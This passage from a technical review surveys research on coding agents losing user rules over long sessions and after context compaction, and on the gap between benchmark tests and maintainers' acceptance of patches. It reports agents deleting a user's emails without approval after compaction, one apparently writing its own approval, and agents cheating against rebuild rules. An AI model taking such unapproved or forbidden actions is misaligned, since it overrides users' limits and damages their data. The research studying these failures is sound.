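Gamage attributes the decline to the growing amount of text, which leaves less of the model's attention for the rules. Failures did rise with the number of tokens, and the number of turns had no detectable separate effect. But a model may also copy its earlier replies. Each reply that includes the incident number gives it an example to follow. A reply without bullet points offers no visible pattern, and a single slip gives the model bullet points to imitate. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The experiment also tested only formatting rules, so the rates may not apply to a rule such as leaving a certain file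 alone.

### Reminders during the session

Builders of terminal agents, which work through a text command line, report similar problems with rules about how to work. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes an agent instructed to run the tests after every edit. It runs them at first but stops after about 20 tool calls, even though the instruction is still in its context window. Bui saw such failures consistently in sessions with more than 15 tool calls.

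Bui's agent, OpenDev, therefore adds short reminders just before the model decides what to do next. The harness detects eight situations, such as an agent trying to finish while its to-do list has unfinished items. In that case, it lists the items in a message that appears to come from the user, because reminders sent as system instructions worked less well in early trials. The harness repeats a to-do reminder at most twice and a reminder about a failed command at most three times. Before Bui added such limits, some agents got stuck responding to the reminders.

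Bui reports that the reminders fixed each kind of failure but gives no success rates. The method also depends on the harness detecting when a rule matters. The eight situations do not include an edit without a test run, so the opening example would need another detector or an entry on the to-do list. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) proposes a more flexible system, in which a second agent keeps notes on requirements and past failures and regularly decides whether the working agent needs a reminder.

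Gamage suggests a simpler schedule: repeat the rules at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3. The experiment didn't test this schedule. The intervals mark the point where compliance with the bullet-point rule falls to 50%, which is late for a rule that matters. They also come from the runs without extra tools, and with those tools Qwen's compliance was far below 50% by turn 5.

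Some evidence suggests that a brief intervention can work late in a session. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, studied 57 real sessions from Claude Code and Codex and tested 23 models on the history of one session. Long coding histories often changed a model's manner, for example by leading it to express personal preferences it would normally deny having. One short exchange containing a reminder restored the usual manner in nearly all the models measured, although control tests suggest a general reset of tone rather than an effect of the reminder's content. These findings concern how a model talks, not whether it follows a project's rules.

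### How compaction replaces a conversation

Compaction has three steps, which Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe for Codex and several similar agents.

1. **Trigger.** The harness starts compaction when the history reaches a set share of the context window, or length of history ≥ α × size of window. If α is 0.8 and the window holds 128,000 tokens, this happens at 102,400 tokens. Many harnesses wait until the window is 90–95% full.
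2. **Summary.** The harness sends the history to a model with a fixed request to summarize it.
3. **Replacement.** The summary takes the place of the history, and the agent continues from there.

The next compaction summarizes a history that begins with the previous summary, so a detail missing from the first summary will usually be missing from the second. Codex shows users a warning that multiple compactions can make the model less accurate. Harnesses often keep the full record on disk, but summarizing it again before every step would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that Claude Fable 5 would need about 26 minutes and $13 to write a single 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history.

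Some instructions can return to the context window after compaction even if the summary omits them. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code reloads the project's main context file after compaction, but reloads rules tied to particular files or folders only when it accesses a matching file. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of agents' source code, found that Codex reinserts its initial context and that another agent prompts the model to check its summary for important omissions. An instruction that the user typed halfway through a session usually survives only if the summary includes it.

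Summaries tend to keep the goal and lose the limits because their purpose is to let the work continue. Anthropic's standard summary request, for example, covers the current state, next steps and lessons learned. The agent needs the goal to continue at all, whereas it can keep working, though not correctly, without knowing a limit. The goal also leaves traces elsewhere. If the theatre's agent forgets that it was removing duplicate addresses, it can work that out from the half-finished `unique_emails` function, but nothing in the sign-up form shows that the manager wanted it left alone.

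### Unapproved deletions after compaction

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies what the paper calls side constraints, which are instructions that limit how an agent may do its task and stay in force until the user withdraws them. The first experiment imitates an incident in which an agent reportedly began deleting a user's email after compaction. The researchers asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, but not to act until told. The harness compacted the history when it reached 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then told the agent to continue, but never approved a deletion.

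The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted some afterwards in 30. In one of these, the summary gave the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had asked only for suggested deletions, and the agent deleted ten. The 100 sessions came from only 20 histories, each continued with five different phrases such as "Keep going", so they are not 100 independent trials. Still, the agent deleted emails much more often when the summary omitted the instruction (28 of 75 sessions, or 37%) than when the summary kept it (two of 25, or 8%).

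Wang and colleagues then repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, starting from the same summaries and mailboxes. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. This is good evidence that the missing instruction caused many of the deletions, but having the instruction in view did not always prevent them. In one of the 13 sessions, the agent appeared to write its own approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

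### How many constraints survive

To measure the loss more broadly, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 constraints, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf". They inserted each one at the start of 50 long histories in each of three settings: agents using tools, research on the web, and ordinary chat. They also found 126 constraints in real GitHub issues and paired them with the sessions where coding agents had worked on those issues. After compaction, they used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the summary still stated the constraint. Its judgments matched a human reviewer's on all 50 summaries in a blind check.

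| Compaction method | Tool use | Research | Chat | GitHub issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.5% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes less important words | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% | 22.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 27.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% | 21.4% |
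| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% | Not tested |

The Pi prompt, which the OpenClaw agent uses, has a separate heading for constraints and preferences. The methods kept an average of 17% of the inserted constraints, with results ranging from 0% to 98%. GPT-5.4-mini, the only commercial model, averaged 50%, on histories more than twice as long. Without it, the overall average is about 6%.

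The chat histories are also artificial. Wang and colleagues made each one by joining about 128 separate conversations, so a summarizer had more reason to treat an early instruction as out of date. The GitHub sessions are more realistic, and no method kept more than 28.6% of their constraints. Agents sometimes restated a constraint as they worked, which probably explains why keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5% of the constraints in these sessions.

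Retention was higher in shorter histories, reaching about 90% in tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens. It also depended on where the constraint appeared. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of constraints from the start of a tool-use history, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. Marking an instruction as important helped somewhat. With Anthropic's prompt, it raised the same model's retention from 9.1% to 22.0%.

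### Effective retention

A constraint that is missing from the summary does no harm if the model would have complied anyway. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues also tested behaviour. For example, after a constraint against sending emails, the user asks the agent to email Sarah, and the model chooses between drafting the message and sending it. Effective retention measures how much of a constraint's possible effect remains after compaction:

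ER = (compliance after compaction − compliance without the constraint) / (compliance with the constraint restated − compliance without the constraint)

With gpt-oss-120b and Anthropic's prompt on the tool-use histories, compliance was 46.1% without the constraint, 58.5% after compaction and 98.3% with the constraint restated after the summary:

ER = (58.5 − 46.1) / (98.3 − 46.1) = 12.4 / 52.2 ≈ 23.8%

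A value of 100% would mean that compaction left the constraint's effect intact, and 0% that it removed the effect entirely. The raw figure of 58.5% is much higher than 23.8% because the model often picked the compliant answer by default.

Some of that loss may have causes other than compaction. When gpt-oss-120b received the full history, with the constraint still at the start, it complied only 65.1% of the time. That is an effective retention of 36% on the same scale, so the instruction had lost much of its influence even without compaction. When Qwen3-30B answered the questions instead, it complied more often after compaction (59.8%) than with the full history (45.7%), perhaps because a short summary made the surviving constraints easier to use.

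A more realistic test gives clearer evidence that compaction reduces compliance. Wang and colleagues let gpt-oss-120b write freely and call tools under six of the constraints. It complied 73.4% of the time with the full history but only 31.8% after compaction, close to the 27.8% it scored when given no constraint. Restating the constraint raised compliance to 99.7%, which also fits the prediction that repeating an overlooked instruction helps. McMillan found that an instruction's position within a 500-line file made no difference, but the histories in Wang and colleagues' test were far longer.

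### Results for larger commercial models

The evidence from larger commercial models is mixed. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, asked agents to rebuild command-line programs from copies they could run but not read. The task prompt had three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. All the agents ran in the OpenCode harness, where the instructions for each summary explicitly called for lasting constraints.

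| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average number of rules missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

A run's first summary was missing an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Part of that rise may come from the mix of models, because the GPT models usually compacted more often than Claude and so account for more of the late summaries.

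Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real Claude Code sessions containing 269 constraints from users. The next summary kept 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second, stricter judge. The 17% average from Wang and colleagues is therefore a poor estimate for everyday use of Claude Code. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the limits on what to change, as would be expected if they were written to continue the task.

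Benchmark scores can hide this loss. Compacting earlier, and so more often, made no measurable difference to the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the study's three benchmarks. Salle and colleagues suggest that the agents could recover most of what they needed by rereading their own files, which don't contain the rules.

It is less clear how much harm the missing rules do. Counting each rule once per compaction, agents in the rebuilding tasks broke 0.6% of the rules that the latest summary had dropped and 0.3% of those it had kept. In the real sessions, they broke 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 kept ones (19%). Agents broke dropped rules more often in both settings, but either difference could easily be chance (p = 0.33 and p = 0.28). Compaction also can't explain most of Claude Opus 4.6's violations, because in 10 of the 12 runs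 in which it cheated, it had broken a rule before the first compaction.

### Storing constraints apart from the summary

Because summaries lose constraints even when the prompt asks for them, Wang and colleagues took that job away from the summarizer. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and decides whether it contains an instruction meant to last. If so, it adds the instruction to a separate list. At compaction, the harness attaches the list to the end of the summary:

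new context = summary of the history + list of constraints

The list contained 93.7% of the constraints in the tool-use setting, 95.1% in research and 90.3% in chat. Average compliance rose from about 54% to between 93.4% and 96.3%, close to what Wang and colleagues achieved by restating each constraint by hand. Adding a request for constraints to Anthropic's prompt helped much less. In the chat setting, it raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B. Maintaining the separate list takes at most 13 seconds of processing per 100,000 tokens of history.

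These tests favour the method because the inserted constraints began with "For the rest of this session". A real user might just say "leave the form alone" without specifying whether that applies to one edit or the whole project. The small model looks for constraints only in the user's messages, so it would miss a rule in a file the agent opened, such as the policy in Gamage's experiment. Wang and colleagues describe how the model adds constraints but not how it removes one that the user has withdrawn.

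Another approach, used by OpenDev, is to save the whole conversation to a file before a full compaction and put the file's location in the summary. Salle and colleagues tried a similar method, which did not improve benchmark scores, and they did not report whether it helped agents follow the rules. An agent that has lost a rule may have no reason to look for it in the file. If a list of rules is attached to the summary, the model sees the rule without having to search.

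## Reviews of test-passing patches by maintainers and against design rules

The experiments above mostly check whether an agent meets a given requirement or rule. Other researchers take patches that a benchmark has graded as correct and ask whether the project would accept them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave such patches to maintainers. Yu and colleagues compared patches with design rules taken from old code reviews.

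### METR's blind review

METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote the patches: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

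Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed the 31 that had failed, to check the tests. These patches covered 27 issues, and only one issue had a valid patch that failed the tests. The main results are therefore based on the assumption that maintainers would reject any patch that fails the tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them where any patch came from. They worked on GitHub, as in a real review, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. They had no automated checks, because METR could not keep those running on old versions of the code, but they knew that the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them not to object to missing tests, since the agents had no instructions to write proper ones.

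Hiding the author matters because reviewers may treat AI-written code differently. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), developers rated how willing they would be to accept, without asking for an explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing its behaviour, 146 respondents rated the AI-generated version lower than the human one, and 21 rated it higher. The question about the human version always came first, and the two questions had different wording, so the true bias is probably smaller. METR's blinding was imperfect, since maintainers may have recognised patches that their project had merged, or guessed from a patch's style that an AI had written it.

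### Adjusting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 32 of the 47 human patches (68%), although their own projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68:

adjusted merge rate = share of AI patches that maintainers accept / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%. Averaged over the five models, the test pass rate was 34.9 percentage points above the unadjusted merge rate and 24.2 points above the adjusted one (standard error 2.7). From these two gaps, it is possible to work out the approximate averages behind them:

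| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Patches that passed the tests | 57.6% |
| Patches that maintainers accepted | 22.7% |
| Adjusted merge rate | 22.7 / 0.68 = 33.4% |
| Gap after adjustment | 57.6 − 33.4 = 24.2 points |

Maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the test-passing patches, or 58% after the adjustment. METR says in its summary that maintainers would reject roughly half of such patches even after the adjustment, which is slightly more than the 42% these averages imply.

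Dividing the maintainers' acceptance rate by 0.68 gives the true share of good patches only if maintainers accept 68% of good patches and never accept a bad one. If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, about 50% of the test-passing patches would be good, not 58%, because 0.5 × 68% + 0.5 × 10% = 39%.

The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't account for this uncertainty. The gap would be about 16 points at the low end of that range and 30 at the high end, so its existence is much more certain than its size.

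The human patches had a clear advantage because they were final versions, whereas each AI patch was a first attempt with no feedback. *Does Code Review Promote Conformance?* (Sri-iesaranusorn, Kula and Ishio, 2021) examined 27,736 patches to OpenStack, a cloud-computing project, and found that patches resembled previously accepted code more closely after review than before. Because the agents received no feedback, METR doesn't conclude that they were incapable of writing acceptable patches. It expects that better prompting and other changes to how people use the agents could fix many of the problems.

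### How far maintainers disagree

After the adjustment, the gap between tests and maintainers was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so the difference between them could come from the projects' standards or from the reviewers' habits. The two scikit-learn maintainers divided the patches at random, so METR's results don't show how often two maintainers would agree about the same patch.

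Evidence from ordinary code review suggests that maintainers would often disagree about the same patch. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (2021) examined OpenStack and Qt, a toolkit for building applications. Among patches that received more than one score, 15% to 37% received both positive and negative scores. In one case from Qt, a reviewer approved a patch and another blocked it because its scope was too narrow. They argued for five days without agreeing, and a month later the author abandoned the patch.

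METR also asked the maintainers how much progress each patch made towards one they could merge. They rated the human patches at 90% on average, which means many of the human patches they rejected were close to acceptable. When METR counted any patch rated above 80% as a success, the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests, so disagreement over small final corrections can't account for most of the gap.

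### Reasons for rejection and the trend

The maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection. "Core functionality" meant that the patch did not correctly resolve the issue or had bugs. "Breaks other code" meant that it damaged something elsewhere in the project. "Code quality" covered verbose code and code that broke the project's standards. Only this last category is mainly about how the code is written, since the other two involve wrong behavior that the tests missed.

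The reasons patches fell short varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more test-passing patches that failed to do the job. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

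METR found some evidence that the gap was growing. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points per year more slowly than the test pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. This falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, merge rates instead rose faster than test scores.

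A blog post on Entropic Thoughts draws a stronger conclusion from METR's merge rates, that language models had not become better programmers for over a year. Its author fitted several curves to the rates and found that a flat line predicted them better than a rising one (an error score of 0.0100 against 0.0129). The data cover five models, which are too few to support that conclusion. A flat merge rate also wouldn't rule out improvement, since a patch rejected only for its style is better than one that fails the tests.

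The newest model METR tested dates from late 2025, and all the patches came from a single harness. The gap may be much larger or smaller for newer models.

### How SWE-Shield extracts design rules

Maintainers' verdicts show whether they would merge a patch, but the reasons they give are broad. To get more specific rules for SWE-Shield, Yu and colleagues had a language model read past pull request discussions, six comments at a time. The model listed the design suggestions and the reviewers' reasons for them, and left out procedural requests such as "please rebase".

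Suppose a reviewer on the theatre's project wrote, "Compare addresses through `normalize_email`, so we can change the rule in one place." The system finds the lines the reviewer commented on and compares the first version of the patch with the final one. If the final code follows the suggestion, the system marks it as adopted and records when it applies, here whenever code compares addresses. It keeps rejected suggestions as background because they can show which alternatives the developers considered.

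The system then groups suggestions that deal with the same problem, using a similarity score:

similarity = 0.8 × similarity of meaning + 0.2 × closeness in the review history

Closeness is 1 for suggestions from the same discussion and 0.3 for those from the same pull request, with small bonuses for the same file or a similar date. Groups form at a score of 0.6 or more. Without the bonuses, two suggestions from the same discussion need a similarity of meaning of at least 0.5, while two from unrelated pull requests need 0.75. A language model turns each group into one or more rules. Each rule describes a design problem, lists the acceptable options and the conditions for each, and includes example code.

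This produced 10,885 rules. Two experienced developers checked a sample of 374 and judged 90.4% valid. To find the rules relevant to a benchmark issue, Yu and colleagues looked for rules based on the review of the human fix and rules similar in meaning to the changes in that fix. Annotators then checked the matches and kept 1,787 rules for 495 issues, an average of 3.6 per issue. Of these issues, 236 come from Django and SymPy in SWE-bench Verified and 259 from four projects in SWE-bench Pro.

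Under one rule, a Django function that locks a file should catch only `BlockingIOError`, the error that means another program holds the lock. The agent's patch caught every `OSError`, a much wider group of errors, so a program could continue after an unrelated failure as if the file were merely locked.

Yu and colleagues matched rules to issues by looking at the human fix, so some rules may depend on evidence that an agent does not have. For example, if a reviewer first stated a rule while reviewing that fix, the agent could not have read the comment. It might still infer the rule from the surrounding code, but the annotators checked only whether the rule was relevant and specific enough to verify, not whether an agent could have discovered it. SWE-Shield may therefore contain some requirements that an agent could not guess, as the benchmarks that OpenAI audited do.

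### Passing tests and satisfying the rules

Three language models judge each patch against each rule. They label the rule satisfied, violated or neutral, which means that it doesn't apply to what the patch changed. A label of satisfied or violated needs two votes out of three. A patch counts as satisfying the design rules only if at least one rule applies and it satisfies every rule that does. Yu and colleagues report these results:

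| Agent and model | Passed the tests | Satisfied the rules | Broke a rule | No rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SWE-bench Verified tasks** | | | | |
| Lingxi, Kimi-K2 | 70.3% | 32.6% | 43.4% | 24.0% |
| Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.8% | 39.2% | 36.7% | 24.2% |
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.0% | 42.8% | 36.2% | 21.0% |
| **SWE-bench Pro tasks** | | | | |
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 41.5% | 39.9% | 18.6% |
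| SWE-agent, Kimi-K2 | 18.2% | 40.7% | 43.1% | 16.2% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 30.4% | 39.1% | 41.1% | 19.8% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.7% | 50.2% | 37.2% | 12.7% |

On the Pro tasks, where all four models ran in the same harness, pass rates differed by a factor of three, but the share of patches that satisfied the rules ranged only from 39% to 50%. Together the models broke 377 different rules, and all four broke 35 of these (9.3%).

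Patches to which no rule applied count against the satisfaction rate, so a rate of 33% doesn't mean that the other 67% of patches broke a rule. This also affects the results for test-passing patches. Live-SWE-agent passed the tests without satisfying the rules on 42.4% of tasks. Patches to which no rule applied account for at most 21.0 percentage points of that, so at least 21.4 points are violations. Between 28% and 47% of its test-passing patches broke a rule.

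Yu and colleagues used Cramér's V to measure how strongly passing tests was associated with satisfying the rules. The measure runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (one outcome completely determines the other). It was between 0 and 0.12 for all seven agents, and none of the associations was statistically significant.

The association between passing the tests and satisfying the rules is weak, but it may not be zero. Live-SWE-agent's patches satisfied the rules in 84 of the 187 cases where they passed the tests (45%) and in 20 of the 56 where they failed (36%; V = 0.07). The other two agents on the Verified tasks showed the same pattern. Together, the three agents satisfied the rules in 41% of passing patches and 31% of failing ones, though these aren't independent trials because the agents worked on the same issues. Yu and colleagues also write that they excluded neutral patches, but their V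 values match a calculation that counts those patches as violations.

### Reliability of the model judges

Errors by the judges would also weaken any measured link between passing tests and following design rules. Yu and colleagues report that at least two of the three judges agreed 95.25% of the time. But three judges picking among the three labels at random would do so 78% of the time, so the figure is weaker evidence of reliable judging than it seems.

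A comparison with people is more informative. Two experts assessed the judges' verdicts on 318 patches, and their labels matched the models' 80.8% of the time. Yu and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.79. These figures are incompatible, because kappa can be no higher than about 0.72 with three labels and 80.8% agreement. If the 80.8% is right, roughly one label in five is in doubt.

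Judging errors add up across rules, just as missed constraints do. If the judges wrongly reported a violation 10% of the time, a patch that followed all three applicable rules could have a 27% chance of being marked as breaking at least one.

Model judges can also be too lenient. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models each review 90 Django patches at three effort levels. All the patches had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but the researchers classified 55 as wrong using stronger tests and checking every label. The models accepted the wrong patches in 290 of 495 reviews (59%) and rejected correct ones in 27 of 315 (9%). Even the strictest setting, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, accepted 45% of the wrong patches.

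If SWE-Shield's judges are also too lenient, agents break more rules than the results suggest. But those judges are given the rule to look for, whereas Shen and colleagues gave their reviewers only the issue and the code. Some of the reviewers' apparent leniency may also be reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not require what the stronger tests check.

SWE-Shield also lacks a human baseline like the 68% in METR's study. Yu and colleagues found by inspection that some patches written and approved by developers also break relevant rules, but they don't report how often. An agent's 43% would be a serious shortfall if developers' patches satisfied all the rules 95% of the time, but close to normal practice if the developers' rate were 50%.

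### Supplying the rules

Yu and colleagues tested whether agents break design rules because they don't know them. They gave the agents the rules for each issue and asked them to revise their patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest drop in the share of patches that broke a rule, 6.35 percentage points, from 37.15% to 30.80%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share fell from 39.92% to 35.27%. Test pass rates rose slightly for GPT-5 and fell for the other models.

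In one failed revision, the rule was to reuse the project's `min` and `max` functions wherever they were available. The agent recognised those functions but didn't make them its first choice, so its code still did the calculation itself in some cases.

These small improvements count against the idea that agents break rules mainly because nobody states them. But the agents were revising patches they had already written, which may have made them keep a poor design, and the judges' errors make small changes hard to measure.

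In *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided model judges by using only rules that a program can test. They took requirements from real code reviews, planted bugs in other projects where similar requirements made sense, and wrote one test for the bug and another for the rule. In one task, a data-analysis library had to raise an error for unsupported data types, and the rule required the message to name the type. A patch that raised the error without naming the type would fix the bug but break the rule.

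Four models attempted 303 such tasks with the rule in the prompt. They produced 644 patches that fixed the bug, and 221 of those (34%) still broke the rule. Stating the rule in the prompt raised the share of GPT-5.5's successful fixes that followed it from 54.6% to 70.5%, while the model fixed about the same number of bugs. The other three models also followed the rules more often, but their bug-fix rates fell by 3.3 to 9.9 percentage points.

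So stating the rule removed about a third of GPT-5.5's violations, compared with about a sixth of Claude Sonnet 4.5's in SWE-Shield. Violations in SWE-Gate may be more common than in everyday work, because He, Wang and colleagues kept only tasks in which a natural fix could break the rule. Each model also attempted each task only once under each condition. But each patch either passes or fails the tests, so judging errors like those in SWE-Shield can't explain the remaining violations.

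### Evidence from 2026 models

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's blind review with models released in 2026, though newer studies cover related questions. For *SecProbe* (2026), security experts judged 8 of 100 test-passing security patches incomplete. They reviewed a patch only when two model-generated ratings of it differed by more than 20 points out of 100, so they may have missed other incomplete patches. They judged whether the patch closed the security hole, not whether the project would merge it.

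The closest successor is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. The developers divided their criteria into blockers, which a patch must meet to be merged, and less serious points such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets. Tests check behaviour, and a language model grades most questions of code quality.

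One task was to send every warning in a program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. For warnings that ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the program's error output. The user would see the same message, but if the developers later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

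In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest overall score on the 150 tasks, 51.8%, but scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest. The second version of the benchmark has larger tasks and more blockers. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports scores on this version of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 28.6% for Grok 4.7. Since no patch can score more than 100%, at least 45.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's patches must have cleared every blocker, and the true share is probably higher.

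These scores can't show whether the gap METR found has narrowed. The developers chose difficult tasks, and a low score can reflect wrong behaviour as well as poor design. The standard may also be stricter than the one projects apply in practice. In 80% of the tasks in the second version, the reference solution differs from the patch the project originally merged, partly because Cognition's reviews often found subtle problems in the merged patches.

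## Measurements of unneeded edits and mismatches between files

Researchers can measure some faults in a patch without relying on human reviewers, who often disagree, or model judges, which make mistakes. One method is to undo part of the patch and rerun the tests, which shows whether the tests depend on that part. Another is to look for contradictions between files, such as code that reads a setting nobody has declared.

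### Patch size and over-editing

The earliest evidence that agents over-edit came from the size of their patches. Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, examined the successful patches of 28 systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of November 2025. They divided the number of lines each patch added or deleted by the number in the developer's patch, then averaged the ratios for each system. All 28 systems changed more lines than the developers, and the median system changed 121.78% more.

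An average of ratios gives small fixes a lot of weight. If the developer changed one line and the agent changed five, that task counts as 400% more. Some of the extra lines were tests or scripts for reproducing the bug. The four systems with the largest patches left such files behind most often. However, these files can't explain the median result, because half of the systems had them in seven or fewer of their successful patches.

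A cleaner measurement needs a task whose smallest possible fix is known. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to repair them. Undoing the planted bugs never takes changes to more than two lines. They measured how far each repair went beyond that:

excess = distance(buggy code, model's repair) − distance(buggy code, smallest repair)

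The distance is the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. The average excess for frontier models was 0.195, or roughly a fifth of the function. In one case, a one-line change would have fixed the bug, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and type conversions. The one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version pass the same five tests.

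The request ended with "Fix and complete my function", which may have led the models to add code. When Zhu, Lim and Kan also told the models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the excess fell to 0.131 and the pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. Such instructions don't always work, though. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), frontier models such as GPT-5.1-Codex passed more than 76% of the tests, but fewer than 45% of their edits were necessary, even though they were told to make minimal changes.

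Zhu, Lim and Kan checked 100 repairs with a high excess. Of the clear cases, 82.3% contained unnecessary edits, and the rest were valid alternative fixes. The functions average only about ten lines, so these results don't show how much agents over-edit in a whole project.

### Necessity precision

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, developed a method at Microsoft that works on whole projects and doesn't require a known smallest fix. It has four steps:

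1. Replay the agent's recorded edits on the original files, noting which step of the session wrote each line. Discard the session if the result differs from the patch the agent submitted.
2. Split the patch into units, which are blocks of neighbouring changed lines. A new file counts as one unit.
3. Undo one unit and leave the rest of the patch in place.
4. Run the task's tests. If they fail, the patch needed that unit. If they pass, the unit was unneeded. Restore it and repeat with the next one.

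The result is the patch's necessity precision:

necessity precision = needed units / all units

Suppose that a function called `parse_date` crashes when it receives an empty text, and the task's test requires it to return `None` instead. An agent submits a patch with four units:

| Unit | Tests after undoing it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the input is text | Pass | Unneeded |
| Return `None` for an empty text | Fail | Needed |
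| Rename a variable | Pass | Unneeded |
| Write a message to the debugging log | Pass | Unneeded |

The necessity precision is 1/4. A perfect score of 1 means that undoing any single unit would make the tests fail.

Undoing units one at a time can overcount or undercount unneeded edits. If the agent handles the empty text in two places, the tests still pass when either one is undone, so both count as unneeded, although the patch needs one of them. If the agent adds a pointless helper function and a call to it, removing only the function breaks the program, so the function counts as needed, although both could be removed together.

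### Agents compared with developers

Goel and colleagues applied the method to 7,660 successful sessions by 18 models in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. Of these, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified and 932 on DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks in five programming languages. The researchers graded the developers' patches the same way.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers. That figure counts everything in the agents' patches but leaves out the developers' tests, which the benchmark stores separately. Outside test files, the median ratio was 1.09, and for code alone it was 0.86.

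The agents' extra edits (test edits and unneeded units) were 61% tests, 21% code, 13% documentation, and 5% comments or formatting. Maintainers might well want the tests. When Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the agents' code, the agents' own tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's tests.

For code alone, the agents' average necessity precision was 0.887, compared with 0.864 for the developers. Eleven models did significantly better than the developers, four showed no significant difference, and three versions of Gemini Flash did significantly worse. On DeepSWE, agents and developers scored about the same (0.797 and 0.785), but code made up 58% of the agents' extra edits.

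These averages understate the unneeded edits in both groups. A patch with only one code unit automatically scores 1, because undoing that unit brings back the original bug. More than half of the agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified and half of the developers' have only one unit. Across all patches, about 26% of the agents' code units and 33% of the developers' were unneeded.

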